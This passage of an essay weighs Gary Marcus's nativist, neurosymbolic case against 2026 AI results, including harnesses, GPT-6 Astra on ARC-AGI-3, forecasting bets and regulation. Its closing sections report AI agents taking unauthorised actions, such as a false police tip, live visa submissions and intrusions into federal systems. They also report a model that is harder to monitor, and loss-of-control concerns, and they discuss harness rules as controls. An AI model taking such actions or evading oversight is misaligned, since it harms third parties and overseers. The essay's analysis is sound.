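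The leaked code doesn't support this description of the file. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a harsh critique of the code's quality, gives the same figures for a single function inside print.ts. According to coder-rocks' *Inside Claude Code*, a file-by-file guide to the source, print.ts runs the mode in which another program controls Claude Code. It reads incoming messages and sorts them by type, such as a request to interrupt the current task, switch to another model or end the session. When a person opens Claude Code in a terminal and types, the program uses a different code path.

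The central loop is in another file, query.ts, and every mode uses it. Both studies that trace the architecture place it there, although Tech Trenches repeats a forum commenter's claim that the long function in print.ts also contains the agent's run loop. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, describe the loop in query.ts as a simple cycle that calls the model, runs the tools it requests, and repeats. The branching rules that impressed Marcus mostly handle administrative tasks.

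His broader point still holds despite this mistake. Claude Code is more than a language model, because it also contains a great deal of ordinary symbolic software, which programmers call the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness, which covers everything that connects the model to the world. Claude Code's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes the product as the harness and the model as what is inside it.

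But Marcus's dispute with the empiricists was about how a mind represents the world and generalises from experience, and most of the harness does neither. It checks permissions, stores the conversation, and shortens the record when it grows too long. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic left the reasoning to the model and had the harness carry out its actions. Other designs build more of the reasoning into the software, for example by routing the model through a fixed graph of steps. Anthropic chose not to do this because it assumed that more capable models benefit more from good tools than from a framework that limits their choices.

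Barbaste and colleagues compare coding agents with harnesses of very different sizes. Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines, has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude Code, with hundreds of thousands of lines, scored 72.7%, and the more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. These systems used different models, so we can't use the scores to rank the harnesses. But the scores make it hard to believe that thousands of branching rules explain why coding agents work.

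A better argument for Marcus is that even the smallest harness gives the model a command line. The model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and the computer that runs the program manipulates symbols perfectly. Marcus describes calling code as "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work". The 100-line harness shows only that an agent can do without elaborate rules, because the agent still has symbolic tools.

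This argument, however, depends on how broadly "neurosymbolic" is defined. Soon after his 2019 debate with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Marcus told MIT Technology Review that "almost all the world's software is built on symbols". If any conventional code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then every AI product qualifies, including those that Marcus has criticised as pure deep learning. The claim would then be hard to refute, but it would no longer predict which systems will succeed.

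It is also unclear who built the symbolic part. Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code, said that for one month in late 2025, Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to its own code. A trained network was therefore writing its own harness under human direction, which fits poorly with the idea that designers build the symbolic part and training produces the rest.

### GPT-6 Astra's symbolic notes

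OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a much more interesting case. ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general reasoning, tried it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games draw only on Spelke's core knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Earlier models did terribly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Both often understood the immediate effect of an action but formed a false picture of the whole game.

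According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

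Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. The adapter accounts for the remaining 37 points, but it contains no rules about the games. It gives the model a better memory, which is important engineering but has little to do with innate knowledge of objects or causes.

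Astra's notes caught Marcus's attention. In one game with extending mechanisms, it planned several moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another, it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. P works as a variable, since the position changes from turn to turn while the notation stays the same. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, in a separate and more generous set-up, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

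In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and manipulate symbolic models of the world. He has good reason to be pleased, because he had argued for years that AI needed such models, and one of the strongest systems available uses them on problems it has never seen before. He added that the key question is how robust this ability is.

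But the notes support only one of his two claims, that symbols are useful to a capable mind and perhaps necessary. They are not evidence for the other, that symbols have to be there before learning, because ARC Prize reports that Astra generated the notation itself as it played. Astra's training presumably included a vast amount of algebra and computer code, from which it could have learned to use symbols. Browning and LeCun expected systems to acquire symbols this way, and Marcus would call the result a learned hybrid.

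A nativist can still credit the network's innate design with making this learning possible. OpenAI has also disclosed little about how Astra works, so outsiders can't rule out that its engineers added a symbolic component, though nobody has identified one so far.

One can also read too much into the notes. Under the Standard harness, they were the only memory Astra could carry forward, which gave it a strong incentive to write in shorthand. It did much better when the adapter let it keep its hidden reasoning too, and nobody outside OpenAI can see whether that reasoning is symbolic. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

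### What built-in priors buy

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system that takes the opposite approach and contains no neural network. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

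AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. It repeatedly varies its candidate programs and keeps those that describe the data most compactly. Built-in pattern detectors, which Case and Danger based on core knowledge, guide where it searches first. This is close to what a nativist would build, because the system has concepts such as movement, counting and sameness before it attempts its first puzzle.

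| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% (public tasks) | $0.000035 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement software | 54% | $30 |

The last two rows are ARC Prize's verified results from the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 scored nearly three times as high as AlexNot but cost about 60,000 times as much per task. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because AlexNot's comes from public puzzles. AlexNot's builders combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with about 24%. The pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two approaches seem to solve somewhat different puzzles.

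The right priors can evidently let a system reason with far fewer resources. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus similarly highlights a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. He acknowledges that its designers built it for one purpose and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs. AlexNot has the same limitation. It also had an unusual advantage, because the designers of ARC-AGI deliberately restrict their puzzles to core knowledge, so Case and Danger knew roughly which priors to include. AlexNot still failed on most of the puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 68.8% in early 2026 without anyone writing a list of concepts for it. Case and Danger offer only a design sketch for ARC-AGI-3, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

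### Who should supply the symbols?

Bengio had already accepted much of the case for reasoning with high-level concepts when he debated Marcus in Montreal in December 2019. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, found common ground between them on hybrid systems and more disagreement over terminology and history. But according to gigasquid (2020), in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, Bengio thought deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus thought it needed symbolic methods from outside.

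Bengio had explained his alternative that same month in a talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019). He borrowed psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and proposed that new network designs could extend deep learning to System 2. The main ingredient was attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on a few items at a time and learn which ones matter. Astra fits Bengio's forecast rather well, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. It also fits Marcus's forecast that deliberate reasoning would take a symbolic form.

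LeCun's technical objection is that symbols added from outside are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Backpropagation needs a system whose output changes smoothly as the weights change. An if–then rule gives one answer up to a threshold and a different one after it, which leaves nothing to adjust gradually. This is a real difficulty, but AlphaZero shows one way around it. Its designers let the tree search finish and then trained the network to predict the result, so the training signal never had to pass through the search. AlphaProof likewise needs only a verdict from Lean, which reinforcement learning can use as a reward.

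Sutton objects to symbols that people craft by hand. His objection applies to AlexNot's pattern detectors and AlphaGeometry's engine, which work only in the domains their designers had in mind, but much less to notation that a model invents for a game it has just encountered.

Belle and Marcus argue that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where people need explanations and must trust the result. They are most convincing about trust, because a mathematician can rely on a proof that Lean has checked without trusting the network that wrote it, provided the formal statement matches what she meant. Nobody has a comparable checker for a medical diagnosis or a news summary, the kinds of open-ended tasks on which Marcus expects models like Astra to struggle.

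## What does the nativist view imply for forecasts and for risk?

Nativism implies that training today's AI systems on more data won't be enough to reach human-level intelligence, because they lack built-in structure that it requires. Marcus has often concluded from this that human-level AI is a long way off, but nativism alone doesn't support that conclusion. A forecast also requires an estimate of how long it will take to develop the missing structure.

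Marcus made such an estimate in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Marcus uses AGI to mean a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He argued in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, that AGI needs many techniques besides deep learning, and that seven years might be too short to invent them and turn them into products. His evidence came more from engineering than from psychology. Since 2015, Musk had been promising self-driving cars within about two years, and nobody had a good method for building complex cognitive systems, so solving one problem often created another.

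One could accept everything Marcus says about missing ingredients and still expect AGI soon. One reader who commented on the letter wrote that AGI would "definitely occur by 2029" but through techniques unlike deep learning. In his 2018 appraisal of deep learning, Marcus thought major progress "might quickly follow" if machines could set their own goals and reason abstractly. He also granted that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". His forecasts therefore depend on how much deep learning can do with finite data and computing power. They also depend on whether someone has to invent the missing ingredient or networks can learn it, as they seem to have done with variable binding.

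### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". This prediction is hard to score because he hedged it and gave no date. His March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, made a more specific case. OpenAI had found that language models improved predictably with scale, but Marcus objected that its researchers had measured word prediction rather than understanding. He added that such "scaling laws" are only observed trends, which can end. He also cited research in which larger models stopped improving on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and concluded that the field might already be near "a point of diminishing returns".

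Marcus's examples of deep learning's weaknesses are now dated. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus also highlighted a contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He suspected that it won because each game generates a new dungeon, so a player can't memorise the board. Current language models easily handle commonsense stories like the one about juice, and GPT-6 Astra has worked out games it had never seen before.

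Marcus stood by the essay in *Two years later* (2024), saying he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, which is a narrower claim than its title makes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that four drivers of recent progress have all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and the software around agents.

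On the narrow reading, Marcus was partly right, since developers did have to add other methods to pretraining. But the essay was wrong as a forecast about deep learning, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning still use deep networks, and only the software around agents looks much like the symbolic machinery he recommended.

### The offers to Musk

The 2022 letter also contained a bet. Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

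- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose $100,000 if AI managed at least three of the tasks, and he later specified that the same system had to do them. Other people added money, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that the pool had reached half a million dollars and that Musk had not replied.

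Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against that too, and that an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't take this bet either, which Marcus would have won. Marcus has generally done best when betting against the most extreme forecasts.

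### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Marcus on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to consider those odds fair. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that require physical action, such as cooking.

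| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Visual perception remains a weak point |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably feasible, if the answers are reliable enough |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without inventing facts | Writing is easy for models, but one invention spoils the result |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | Astra has done this in small turn-based games |
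| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Software can check the citations, but not the quality of the argument |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents write large programs, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Proofs of long-open conjectures come closest |
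| Convert published proofs into a checkable form | Models already do this for many of their own proofs |

AI has advanced furthest on the mathematical task. Davis, who framed the task, made it easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system now has to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas into checkable code without a single failure, and the proofs can rely only on results that are in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with such code, which shows that models can do this kind of work at scale, but converting other people's papers with no failures is harder. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded a separate bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

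In coding, the obstacle is reliability more than program length. Agents already write much of the software at AI companies, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved. Most of that review would be unnecessary if agents could be trusted to write bug-free code. But human teams rarely produce 10,000 lines without a bug, so the task as written requires more than ordinary professional skill.

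On 3 September 2026, before OpenAI posted its manuscripts, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He seems to have used a stricter standard than the bet does. The judges are supposed to ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. Several of the ten could already meet that standard, though the judges would have to decide.

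Marcus could still easily win. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so failing at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would be enough, even if AI did everything on the list that ordinary adults and most experts can do. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus also gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030. That is roughly the threshold in the bet he offered Musk, who ignored it, so forecasters expected that Marcus would have lost that one. A win over Brundage would be weak evidence about whether AI needs innate structure.

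### Who forecast AI progress best?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests it would have been better to expect what they predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

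Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

These results count against the general expectation that deep learning would soon slow down. They count less against Marcus's second offer to Musk, which concerned an extreme claim about AI exceeding every human. Todd's comparison also covers only 18 months, so the trend could still stop. But anyone who still predicts that progress will stall should explain why the methods that worked through 2026 will stop working, not just point to an ingredient that was missing in 2018 or 2022.

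### The financial predictions

Marcus has separately warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He reasoned that companies were using similar techniques on similar data, so none could keep a lead and price wars would erode profits. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, on 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026) listed six-month falls of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for the data-centre company CoreWeave. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

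Three days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have popped. He doubted that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could justify the valuation the company hoped for, and wrote that it would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Anthropic went public that week in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

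AI stocks may fall much further, but that wouldn't show that machines need innate structure, because investors can overpay for a technology that works and competition can wipe out its profits. Marcus's main financial argument assumes that several companies can build similarly good models. His technical views matter only to his additional argument that unreliable models give customers a poor return. The evidence on demand is mixed. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, ahead of the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected by December. But AI Forecast Ledger also cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections.

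### From science fiction to regulation

In 2018 Marcus thought apocalyptic fears about AI were still science fiction. His biggest fear was that the field would get stuck, refining one class of models that brought easy gains while neglecting riskier ideas. He also worried that disappointed investors would cause another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding like that of the 1970s.

In May 2023 Marcus sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing, where both men urged politicians to consider regulation, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). In an excerpt in Hygonews' *Kennedy*, he told the senators that safety research should cover both short-term and long-term risks, and that funders should aim for more trustworthy models instead of just bigger ones. The terms of the Brundage bet also record the concern that AI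 might advance rapidly without major progress on aligning it with human values.

Marcus's warnings became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that voluntary measures by companies were inadequate. The following week, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus expected AI to cost lives and wanted more regulation than the White House's safety framework provided.

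At the Vatican in late October, Marcus agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the industry's current path is "untenable". In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) also endorsed Pope Leo XIV's call for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, and objected to treating the current path as inevitable. His political position is connected to his nativism because he thinks that better designs exist and that the industry is neglecting them.

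### Danger without general intelligence

Marcus's argument implies that the danger from AI grows with the number of important jobs people give these systems, even if the systems don't become any smarter. Neural networks are least dependable in unusual situations. In his 2022 essay, he described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, so the human driver had to take over. Such errors matter little when a phone sorts holiday photos, but they can kill people when a network is used in a car or a hospital. Engineers also can't trace the fault through a network as they would in an ordinary program. They can add data, retrain and test again, often without knowing whether they have fixed the cause.

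Anthropic gave some examples in an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its Claude models. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website.

Symbols could make some of these errors easier to prevent. Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from submitting forms on live websites during a test. If every planned action explicitly names its type and its target, an engineer can write one rule:

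if action = submit and target = live site, then block

A rule defined over variables covers websites that an AI agent has never encountered, and a separate program can check every action against it beforehand. If the rule exists only as a tendency in a network's weights, training can make violations rarer, but nobody can easily check that it holds for an unfamiliar site.

However, the rule doesn't have to be innate, or even inside the model. The permission checks in Claude Code's harness already work in much this way, and Anthropic responded to the incidents by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. Such barriers work only when software can detect a violation. A program can easily detect that an agent is contacting the police, but to block only false tips it would have to determine whether each tip is true.

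### Clear symbols and wrong goals

A system with explicit symbols can also pursue the wrong goal. For example, a planner with a readable instruction to minimise the number of open customer complaints might close every complaint without helping anyone. A reader could find the faulty instruction more easily than in a neural network, but only if they realised it was faulty. Explicit rules also become hard to check when thousands of them interact.

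Astra is a more awkward case for Marcus. He welcomed its symbolic models of game worlds as a vindication, but in the same post he noted that it appeared harder to monitor than earlier systems and warned against combining greater capability with less oversight. A model that learns its own symbols can end up with ones that people can't read, or use them in reasoning that people never see. The safety argument is strongest when people choose the symbols and define them. It therefore depends more on nativism than his argument about capability does, since learned symbols may be enough to make a system capable.

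Incompetence also doesn't explain some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) describes a series of cases in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. Breaking into a system usually requires finding a weakness and carrying out several steps correctly. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the hearing he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. He was worried about systems becoming too powerful to control, a different concern from a car misreading a stop sign.

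Marcus can fairly reply that an agent that ignores its limits is unreliable, however skilled it is. That reply uses "unreliable" for two different problems, mistakes at an assigned task and actions nobody authorised. More capable models may make far fewer mistakes, which should make agents safer at their assigned tasks. But an agent that does things nobody authorised may become more dangerous as it improves, because it will succeed more often.

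Marcus's case for regulation holds even if his forecasts are wrong. If current methods are near their limits, governments still have to deal with unreliable systems in wide use. If progress continues as Todd describes, they will face more capable agents and have less time to write rules.
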